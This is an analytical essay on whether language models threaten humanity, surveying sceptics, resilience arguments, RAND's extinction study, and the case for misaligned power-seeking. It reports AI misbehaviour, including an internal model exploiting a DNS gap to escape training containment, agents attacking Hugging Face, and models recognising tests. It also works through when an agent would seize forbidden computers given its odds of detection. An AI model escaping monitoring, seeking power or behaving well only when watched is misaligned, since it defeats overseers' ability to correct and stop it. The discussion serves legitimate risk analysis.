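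Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that models extrapolate from their training data rather than merely recite it, and they leave open how far extrapolation can go. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows exactly how in-context learning works. This weakens the reassurance, because if a model can infer a rule from three examples by a process that nobody fully understands, it is hard to say which rules it cannot infer.

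### From the experiments to "no existential threat"

Tayyar Madabushi, in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, an essay of February 2025, drew the larger conclusion. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The fear that LLMs threaten humanity rests on reports that they acquire abilities, such as reasoning and planning, that nobody trained into them or can foresee.
2. In-context learning, memory and skill with language explain all of these abilities.
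3. For anything beyond the most obvious tasks, in-context learning requires clear instructions or examples.
4. A system that depends on instructions in this way does not reason or act on its own, so people can predict and control what it does.
5. LLMs therefore pose no existential threat, and there is no evidence that one is imminent.

His example is models that can answer questions about social situations without specific training. Earlier researchers credited them with social knowledge, but later work traced their performance to better instruction-following. He adds that a system that follows instructions without reasoning will sometimes produce fluent nonsense, as when a chatbot invents facts. He allows that "a completely different technology" might one day be dangerous.

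The experiments support the claim that in-context learning explains the abilities of the models tested. But the conclusion also requires two assumptions that the experiments did not test: that all serious worries about AI depend on emergence, and that needing instructions keeps a system under control.

The University of Bath's headline presented the conclusion as if the experiments had established it. Gurevych's university, TU Darmstadt in Germany, reported the same work more cautiously. Its *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024) said the researchers had found no evidence that models were developing a general intelligence that would let them plan or think in complex ways. This describes the evidence in 2024, and the "yet" in the title leaves room for change. But Gurevych went further when she said that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after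 all". Her team had tested finished models and had not tried to control how any of them learned.

### World models, goals and general intelligence

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a different argument based on how LLMs are designed. He says they lack a world model, a system that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A machine with a world model can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action with the best predicted result. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that LLMs are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

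If this is right, it is a serious obstacle to any takeover, which would require many successful actions in unfamiliar conditions. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the plan in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in about 90% of attempts. The obstacle therefore depends on how often agents fail as well as on whether they have a world model, and developers can measure and reduce the failure rate. Agents that work in software can also try something, read the error message and try again, so they can often manage without predicting the result.

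LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about human extinction, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blames OpenAI's badly designed containment for the attack on Hugging Face in July, and said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also expects progress to be gradual, with no sudden appearance of a superhuman system.

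His position is only partly reassuring. In the lecture at Brown, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", so the lack of a world model could cause accidents as well as limit ability. He also expects AI to gain world models eventually, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build AI that has them. That gives him a commercial interest in the failure of LLMs, just as his opponents have one in their success. If AMI Labs succeeds, its products will have world models, so this reason for confidence will not apply to them.

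The economics writer Noah Smith once made a simpler case in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), which compared a chatbot to the trick in which a fake hand pokes out of a sleeve. People assume there is a humanlike intelligence behind good conversation, just as they assume there is an arm behind the hand. Smith listed the ways humanity might die quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and extermination by robots, and found no plausible way for an LLM to cause any of them. He wrote that LLMs only talked, and only when someone told them to. They could not use a banking system or change their internet address unless "that's exactly what we build and train them to do".

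Developers then built and trained them to do such things. In February 2026, Smith wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was now mostly out of its control. When readers asked what had changed his mind, he replied in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had been right about the chatbots of early 2023 but had confused chatbots, which are one way of using LLMs, with LLMs themselves. He said he had missed that code is also a language, which models learn more easily because a computer can check whether the code works.

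This could cause harm in ways he had not considered in 2023. If AI writes the software for tractors, harvesters and food processing, and human programmers lose their skills, a malicious or faulty update could cause mass starvation. He ranks this threat below terrorists using AI to design viruses, partly because a rival company's AI could probably repair the software. He still thinks extermination by robots is highly unlikely in the near future, and he expects that a superintelligence would probably live peacefully with people. He no longer thinks LLMs are harmless by design, but he has not adopted Coxon's view.

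### What changed after the study

The models that Lu and colleagues tested were trained mainly to imitate text, and some were then instruction-tuned. Since then, developers have added extensive reinforcement learning, and an experiment on GPT-3 cannot show what that adds. Berti and colleagues consider the study valuable for its time but question its relevance now that there are reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Those two models are already old by the standards of late 2026.

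Reinforcement learning also makes it less important whether dangerous abilities emerge, because companies now train models to reason, plan and write software on purpose. If a company trains a model to find weaknesses in computer systems, an attacker can exploit the weaknesses it finds, even though the ability was expected. A defender of the study could reply that a company at least knows which skills it has trained and can test for them. That advantage is real but incomplete, because training rewards results and may strengthen methods that nobody intended. Berti and colleagues also describe cases in which training on a narrow task caused misbehaviour in unrelated situations.

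Agents weaken the claim that models stay under control because they need instructions. A person may type only one sentence, and the loop that Newport describes then supplies the later prompts. The model still does nothing without a prompt, but no human has to write or read most of the prompts.

Even a clear instruction sets a goal without specifying how to reach it. The agent that cancelled a stranger's dinner reservation had been clearly told to book a table. The same problem applies to LeCun's remark that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did what they were asked. Amodei stressed that nobody had asked for the attack. Both descriptions fit a case in which people set a task and the agents found a harmful way to do it. Researchers have to observe models to learn how often they do such things, and cannot infer it from the fact that models need a prompt.

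The 2024 result could even be a reason for more concern. If the right examples in a prompt bring out abilities that a model otherwise seems to lack, a test without those examples may miss some of what it can do. Users might then find abilities in the finished model that its makers overlooked. Tayyar Madabushi would answer that in-context learning improves gradually as models get larger, so such discoveries should not be surprising. But this assumes that testers think of the prompts before anyone else does.

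### Mathematics as a test of reasoning

Critics often used to cite mathematics as something language models could not do. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) examined a model that still made mistakes in multiplying large numbers after training on 50 million records of arithmetic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, concluded that such models do not truly understand multiplication, however much data they learn from. His later article in Communications of the ACM, *A knockout blow for LLMs*, described reasoning models as the latest attempts to rescue LLMs from their inherent limitations.

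In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerns a party where any two guests have one of *k* possible relationships, such as friends, colleagues or strangers. How many guests must there be to guarantee that some three of them all have the same relationship to one another? With two kinds of relationship the answer is 6, and with three it is 17. OpenAI's system proved that the number grows superexponentially, meaning that it eventually exceeds 2<sup>*k*</sup>, 10<sup>*k*</sup> and any other fixed number raised to the power *k*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) notes that the models can find difficult proofs as well as counterexamples. He did not think that they were yet better than all humans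 at every part of mathematics, because if they were, they should have produced many more results, given their speed.

On 6 October OpenAI released a broad range of further results from an internal model. Much of the discussion concerned Lean, a program that accepts a formally written proof only if each step follows from what came before. A proof that passes is therefore correct however the model arrived at it.

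This achievement is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs follow instructions without reasoning. A model cannot remember a proof that nobody has written, and an instruction to solve an open problem does not contain the solution. Bigoulaeva and colleagues could still call the achievement extrapolation from training data. But extrapolation would then include solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so being limited to extrapolation would no longer make LLMs safe.

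The best remaining reply is that mathematics is a special case. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the October system might be a legitimate step towards artificial general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificially generated training data, "with no generality whatsoever" beyond a field where a computer can check the answers. He could not tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods and failure rate. He was notably less confident than in 2023, but he has not conceded that the models reason. Some scientists who study the question have not conceded it either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) described the science as "far from settled".

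LeCun accepts that LLMs excel at mathematics and programming, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of his visit to Seoul. He says this is because both involve predictable sequences, and that most of the physical world is far less predictable. He notes that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

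This is a good reason not to infer from a model's brilliant proof that it could run a factory or manipulate a government, since neither task comes with an automatic checker. The argument is much less reassuring about computing. Software is the other field where LeCun concedes that LLMs excel, and an attacker can check at once whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. The botnet that Amodei fears would consist entirely of software, but the machines it disabled might include those that supply food and power.

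## The view that society can withstand powerful models

Someone can accept that language models prove hard theorems and break into computers, and still doubt that they endanger humanity. People decide which systems to connect a model to. Other people run the hospitals and power grids it might damage, and many of them would notice and respond. On this view, the danger depends mostly on how much access people give models and how well they prepare for failures.

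### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough, and that it will change society over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor.

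Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change the world around it. A model might run a simulated power station perfectly but have no power over a real one until somebody connects it. Many warnings about AI assume that a capable enough system will gain power more or less automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this, for example by restricting what a system has access to. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

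They expect slow change because a new method has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. Invention produces a method, such as the LLM, and innovation turns it into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and in the stage they call diffusion, use spreads through society. Electric dynamos, for example, still had little visible effect on productivity nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

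Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

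This account fits medicine better than software. By June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, only a few years after the first useful coding models. AI companies adopt AI faster than almost anyone, and they are the first to run the most capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion doesn't depend on how fast AI methods improve, because both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. That claim looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test rather than a deployed product and didn't require an institution such as a hospital or bank to adopt anything first.

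Their forecast also has limits that reassuring summaries tend to leave out. They describe what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities, and say they do not know what will come after the world they describe. A reader could agree with all of it and still think there was a 5% chance of something far worse.

### Resilience instead of perfect alignment

People can limit the damage a model does even if they cannot be sure it is aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and would put the main defences where harm would occur. A bank that holds back suspicious transfers is protected against theft by AI agents as well as by people. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, regardless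 of the trading programs' goals.

They call this capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it "resilience". They developed the idea in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly, since unemployment was still below 5%, but thought its dangers might justify keeping some products off the market.

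Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such bans would be hard to enforce. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A policy that depends on keeping a capability secret fails as soon as one developer releases a model that has it, but protecting hospitals better would still help after the release.

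Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, including criminals, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan argue similarly about biological attacks. These require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders whether or not AI helped plan the attack.

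Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that, although their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The history of electrification is therefore no reason to feel reassured about attacks. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same ability, and they admit that AI might upset the balance. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now.

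Governments have not done much of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The two call the record so far "underwhelming" and blame a federal government that struggles to pass laws, spend money and coordinate its agencies. Their essays give much stronger support to the claim that society could make itself resilient to AI than to the claim that it already has.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

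In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether AI could cause human extinction, rather than how likely it was to do so. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

The method is useful because one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. Michael Vermeer, the report's first author, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team expected some humans to survive almost anything because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team examined nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering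 the climate to do harm).

Nuclear war looked unlikely to cause human extinction. Even if every warhead exploded, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed. A pandemic was a more credible danger, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive out of eight billion. Many of them would be in isolated places, and extinction would require finding them. People could also survive a great deal of warming in at least some regions. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take a deliberate industrial effort, so large and long that others would probably notice.

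ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the team's finding on extinction as "possible but extremely difficult", with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. It would have to make extinction an objective and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding what it was doing. And it would have to keep running without humans long enough to kill the survivors of the first disaster. The last condition is especially demanding. Today's models run on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with electricity, so a system that killed its maintainers too early would stop running before it had killed everyone else.

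These are good reasons to doubt that extinction would follow quickly from a loss of control. They are weaker evidence about systems far more capable than their makers, because the researchers could only examine scenarios they thought of. The conditions are also not independent. A system that was very good at deceiving people could more easily gain control of factories, which would make it easier to do without human help.

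The first condition may be too strict. Humans have driven many species to extinction without intending to, by taking the land they lived on. An AI that needed land or energy might likewise kill people without aiming to, although it would still have difficulty reaching the last of them.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Even if the danger is real, discussing it could draw attention away from other problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a milder version of Bender's charge of distraction, one that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It argues that researchers and policymakers, who have limited time and money, should give most of their effort to urgent problems while highly capable AI remains a remote prospect, and return to existential risk as the technology approaches general intelligence.

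Brookings called the prospect remote based on the state of AI in July 2025, when it saw "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that agents could complete some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. He has reason to advertise OpenAI's models, but he also said that AI was not yet driving its own improvement without people. The advice to wait is harder to defend now that the technology seems closer.

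The argument also needs evidence that attention to extinction takes attention away from other harms. Brookings names no harm that went unaddressed for this reason. It even observes that policymakers had already moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit.

Much of the work addresses both current harms and later dangers. Brookings accepts that research into why current models misbehave may provide clues about later dangers. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is safer whether criminals or a misaligned agent caused the failure. Lehane discussed slowing AI development in the same statement that endorsed a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. California's legislature had passed that bill alongside another on screening DNA orders. The two problems still compete for specialists, since a researcher can't spend the same month on both.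 That is a reason to weigh them against each other, and the result depends on how likely and how close the larger danger is.

### Defenders who respond too slowly

Resilience works best when defenders can learn from one attack before the next. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a security update, and attackers take 60 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The hospital is safe with a month to spare. Now suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day but the hospital's only to 20, because its staff still have to test the update and find a time to restart the machines. Both sides have better tools, but the hospital is now exposed for 19 days.

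This is a particular problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the slow institutional habits that make sudden mass unemployment unlikely also make it hard for institutions to defend themselves quickly. They could reply that the hospital does not have to stop every attack, provided it has backups and can work on paper for a week. That would be enough against many attacks, but it would help less if the same attack hit every hospital, the power grid and the backup suppliers at once.

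Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t).

The paper's formula compares the ability of AI systems to produce important effects at time *t* with society's ability to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if the systems' ability grows faster than society's. The formula cannot produce a number because nobody has a common unit for the two, and the paper warns that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since there might still be plenty of margin. But the formula does show that slow diffusion helps only if people use the time to improve their defences.

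Fuzzers are also an imperfect precedent, because a language model might conceal flaws from the person running it and a fuzzer does not. If defenders rely on language models to find intrusions, and those models share a fault with the attackers' models, the defence may fail when they need it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that institutions that depend on the same models may fail at the same time.

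*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes the reassuring view more broadly. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that people can safely give risks a low priority merely because they are "speculative". Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. A gradual start is compatible with either view, so the modest economic effects seen so far do not show which is right.

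### Survival without control

RAND considered only extinction, not the other two endpoints, unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment. Obstacles to killing every last person, such as the remoteness of some villages, don't protect anyone's ability to govern.

Slow diffusion may not prevent this kind of loss either, because the loss could happen gradually. For example, a tax office might let a model choose which returns to audit, then let it draft the rules, and eventually have no employee who can do the work without it. Even if the office had tested each step carefully, it could no longer easily reverse the arrangement.

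Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge because more and more people will have the job of supervising AI. Supervisors have control if they can understand a decision and refuse it without unacceptable consequences, but those who approve thousands of decisions a day that they can't check are in charge only in name. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they should have said more clearly that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as sudden catastrophes. A slow loss of human influence is a diffuse risk, and no automatic safeguard would alert people when they need to act.

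### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted part of its work twice in 2026 because of safety concerns. The first pause, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the concern to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

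TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the incident on 20 September that led to the second pause. An internal research model was trying to answer a research question in a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand only two and a half hours later.

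OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted the company as saying it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

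OpenAI then stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. The models also stop if the system itself breaks down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out protections for models during research, use by staff and release to the public. A training job now stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

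People who think society is resilient can cite all this as evidence. The monitoring worked, a human was able to stop the model, and the known damage was slight. Within two months the company had replaced the part that failed. Aviation became safer in much the same way, as engineers investigated accidents and changed the aircraft.

Their opponents can reply that the company had good reason to stop. While trying to answer a question, a model had found a way through a barrier built to contain it, though no one had told it to escape. The emergency shutdown had then failed. They can add that aviation could tolerate crashes and learn from them because no single crash threatened everyone.

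The 35 seconds also covers only the time from the decision to the stop. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. With the new system and an immediate decision, the run would have ended after less than 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. That is a large improvement, but software can do a great deal in 19 minutes, and nobody would decide to stop a model that had avoided detection. Control Room also cannot stop a copy running on someone else's computers. Sienicki and Sienicki list this among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, along with the harm a shutdown would do once people depend on the system.

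OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to build towards. Training resumed three days after the paper came out, when the rules for continuing were still unfinished.

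No law required OpenAI to pause. Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory ones, while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. An 11-day pause is also a much easier test than a long one, and OpenAI has not yet faced a problem that would take a year to fix while its competitors kept going.

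## The view that misaligned models could take control

In September, OpenAI's staff stopped the model that had reached the internet, then built a better way to stop the next one. Some researchers think this kind of correction would fail against a far more capable system, because a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the foundation Open Philanthropy, contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

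Proponents of this view argue that training rewards behaviour, so developers don't directly choose the goals behind it. A system could usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they were, if it had more resources and wasn't switched off. It might therefore behave well during testing and seek power later. Competition would push companies to deploy it before they understood it. If its abilities far exceeded ours, we could not undo the result.

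People who accept this argument differ widely in how confident they are. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give humanity about the same chance against a superintelligence as a top chess player has against a modern chess program. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Carlsmith's first estimate was about 5% by 2070. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) rejects the idea that AI would inevitably or even probably turn against people, but still considers it a real risk.

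### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train an LLM by scoring its behaviour, not by writing a goal into it. MIRI describes AIs as "grown" rather than designed. Different internal goals can lead to the same score. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on customers' ratings. A model that aims to solve customers' problems will do well, and so will one that aims only at high ratings. The two behave differently only when a comforting falsehood would earn a better rating than the truth. If no such case comes up in training, the company can't tell from the scores which model it has.

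Correcting a model's behaviour can also fail to teach it the intended goal. Carlsmith points out that penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

MIRI compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people did not evolve a desire to have as many as possible. They evolved other desires, including a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting the system to adopt that goal. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem.

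Carlsmith acknowledges an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that developers can look for unwanted tendencies and train against them, whereas evolution could not foresee or try to prevent anything. He thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued against relying on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is right and then do it, as some people hope it would. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant system's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would get better at losing if it were made more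 intelligent, rather than discover that it ought to win.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom did not claim that training would probably produce an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand, and nobody can derive a probability of catastrophe from the thesis alone.

#### Whether imitation passes on human values

LLMs may be a bad example of minds with arbitrary goals, because they learn from human writing and might pick up human values from it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this objection in the book's online supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, by describing an actress who learns to predict what every drunk in a particular bar will say. She doesn't get drunk by doing this, and her predictions would get worse if she did. They argue that an LLM likewise learns to predict millions of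 different people, which is a different skill from being one of them. If its makers then have it play a kind person, it is only performing kindness.

This shows that humanlike text isn't proof of humanlike motives, but not that there are any motives behind the performance or that they are dangerous. The actress has a life outside the bar and had wishes before she took the job, and it is unclear what would correspond to this in an LLM. The supplement does not rule out further arguments that the system behind the role might come to resemble that role.

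Amodei thinks something like that does happen. He says Anthropic's research suggests that models acquire many humanlike "personas" from text, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a goal from nothing. If he is right, the imitation objection has some force. But he doesn't find this very comforting, because human writing includes many stories in which AI rebels against humanity, and a model might imitate them. It might also take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. And many people with ordinary values have abused power.

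### Why many goals would lead to power-seeking

A system can have an unintended goal without threatening humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the rest of the world is safe. The danger would be of a different kind if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it.

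Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* gives a reason to expect such behaviour. According to the thesis, some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand would have reason to stay in operation, because it could not count if it were switched off. It would also have reason to keep that goal, because it would count less sand if its programmers made it count seashells instead. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources would also help it. An agent could pursue all these aims without a survival instinct or a love of power.

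Carlsmith cites a simple example from an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams nonetheless learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders locked ramps away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith warns that it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and that the designers apparently wanted to see whether the agents would use tools.

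An agent might find some power useful without trying to take over the world. How much power it seeks depends on the effort and risk involved. Carlsmith notes that most people don't spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The same might apply to an AI agent. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing a task by permitted means. Seizing extra computers would raise this to 99%, but if people notice, they will shut it down and the chance will drop to zero. If the agent cares only about the task, seizing the computers makes sense when its chance of escaping notice is above 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 91%. An agent with the same goal but a lower chance of escaping notice would keep to the rules.

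The example also suggests some ways to reduce the danger. Better monitoring makes an agent less likely to go unnoticed if it uses forbidden means, and an agent that can already do its job well by permitted means has little to gain from them. But if the task can't be done by permitted means at all, the agent has reason to use forbidden ones whenever it has any chance of going unnoticed.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce systems that understand how power would help them but never consider plans that involve it. He suspects this would be hard to achieve, but he lists this part of the argument among those where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

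#### Models without a single lasting goal

The sand-counter has one goal and keeps it forever. An LLM may help one person with a recipe and another with a tax return, tasks with no obvious connection. Amodei says the pessimistic argument relies on a hidden assumption that models must focus on "a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says researchers see something different in practice, and that people who don't work with AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them fail.

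MIRI answers that long tasks require something very much like a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks its plan, and keeps playing to win. An agent that runs a large engineering project also has to keep working towards the result when things go wrong. Companies want agents that can do this, so they will train for persistence, and a persistent agent may treat human interference as another obstacle.

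The answer is convincing about behaviour within a task, but it does not explain a permanent takeover. An agent whose only aim is to repair a program by Friday has no reason to influence what happens after Friday. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation likewise assumes a goal that extends into the future. Humans would permanently lose control only if training produced goals that outlast the task, or if an agent's actions during a short task caused irreversible damage.

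Amodei's version of the argument doesn't need a model to have a single goal. He argues that training produces many strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of them will be coherent, persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might have a power-hungry personality without having reasoned that power would serve some further end. This is easier to believe than the sand-counter story because it assumes much less. But it also gives us less reason to expect a takeover by default, since most strange behaviours might be harmless or too short-lived to matter.

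### Good behaviour during tests

Companies test their models before release, but these tests may miss a dangerous goal. If release would help a system achieve its goal, the system has a reason to do well in the test whatever that goal is. MIRI compares relying on such tests to judging whether somebody would abuse great power by watching how they play a board game when they know you are watching.

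A test for dangerous goals is less informative if the model recognises it. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous goal, and harmless models pass the test 99% of the time. If dangerous models don't recognise the test and pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If they do recognise it and pass as often as harmless models, the chance after a pass is still 10%. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already tell during some of Anthropic's evaluations that it was being tested.

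Carlsmith expects early failures to serve as "warning shots" and thinks they should worry people a great deal. But he expects such failures to become rarer as systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Developers could then mistake the decline for success, or conclude that the earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were not intelligent enough.

Critics can fairly ask what would count against this view, since its holders can treat misbehaviour in a test as a warning and good behaviour as possible concealment. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. Carlsmith, however, expects deception to appear first in crude forms that are easy to spot. If models became steadily more capable and nobody ever found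 such deception, that would be evidence against his version of the view.

Researchers can also use interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent and do. Amodei hopes it will reveal dangerous tendencies that don't show in a model's behaviour, and compares it to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a worn part. MIRI is more pessimistic. It thinks there is no separate "badness" circuit to find, because the abilities that would make a system dangerous are the ones that make it useful. It adds that if developers reject every model with visibly suspicious thoughts, training may favour models whose suspicious thoughts are harder to see.

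### Pressure to deploy

A company may release a system even if it suspects a problem. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees intelligent enough to design vaccines, win elections for clients and plan military campaigns. They don't care about people, but they cooperate in return for rewards. At first, people would keep them locked up and take their advice cautiously. Then a pandemic would arrive, or a rival country would start using its chimpanzees more freely, and people would find it very difficult to refuse the chimpanzees more influence.

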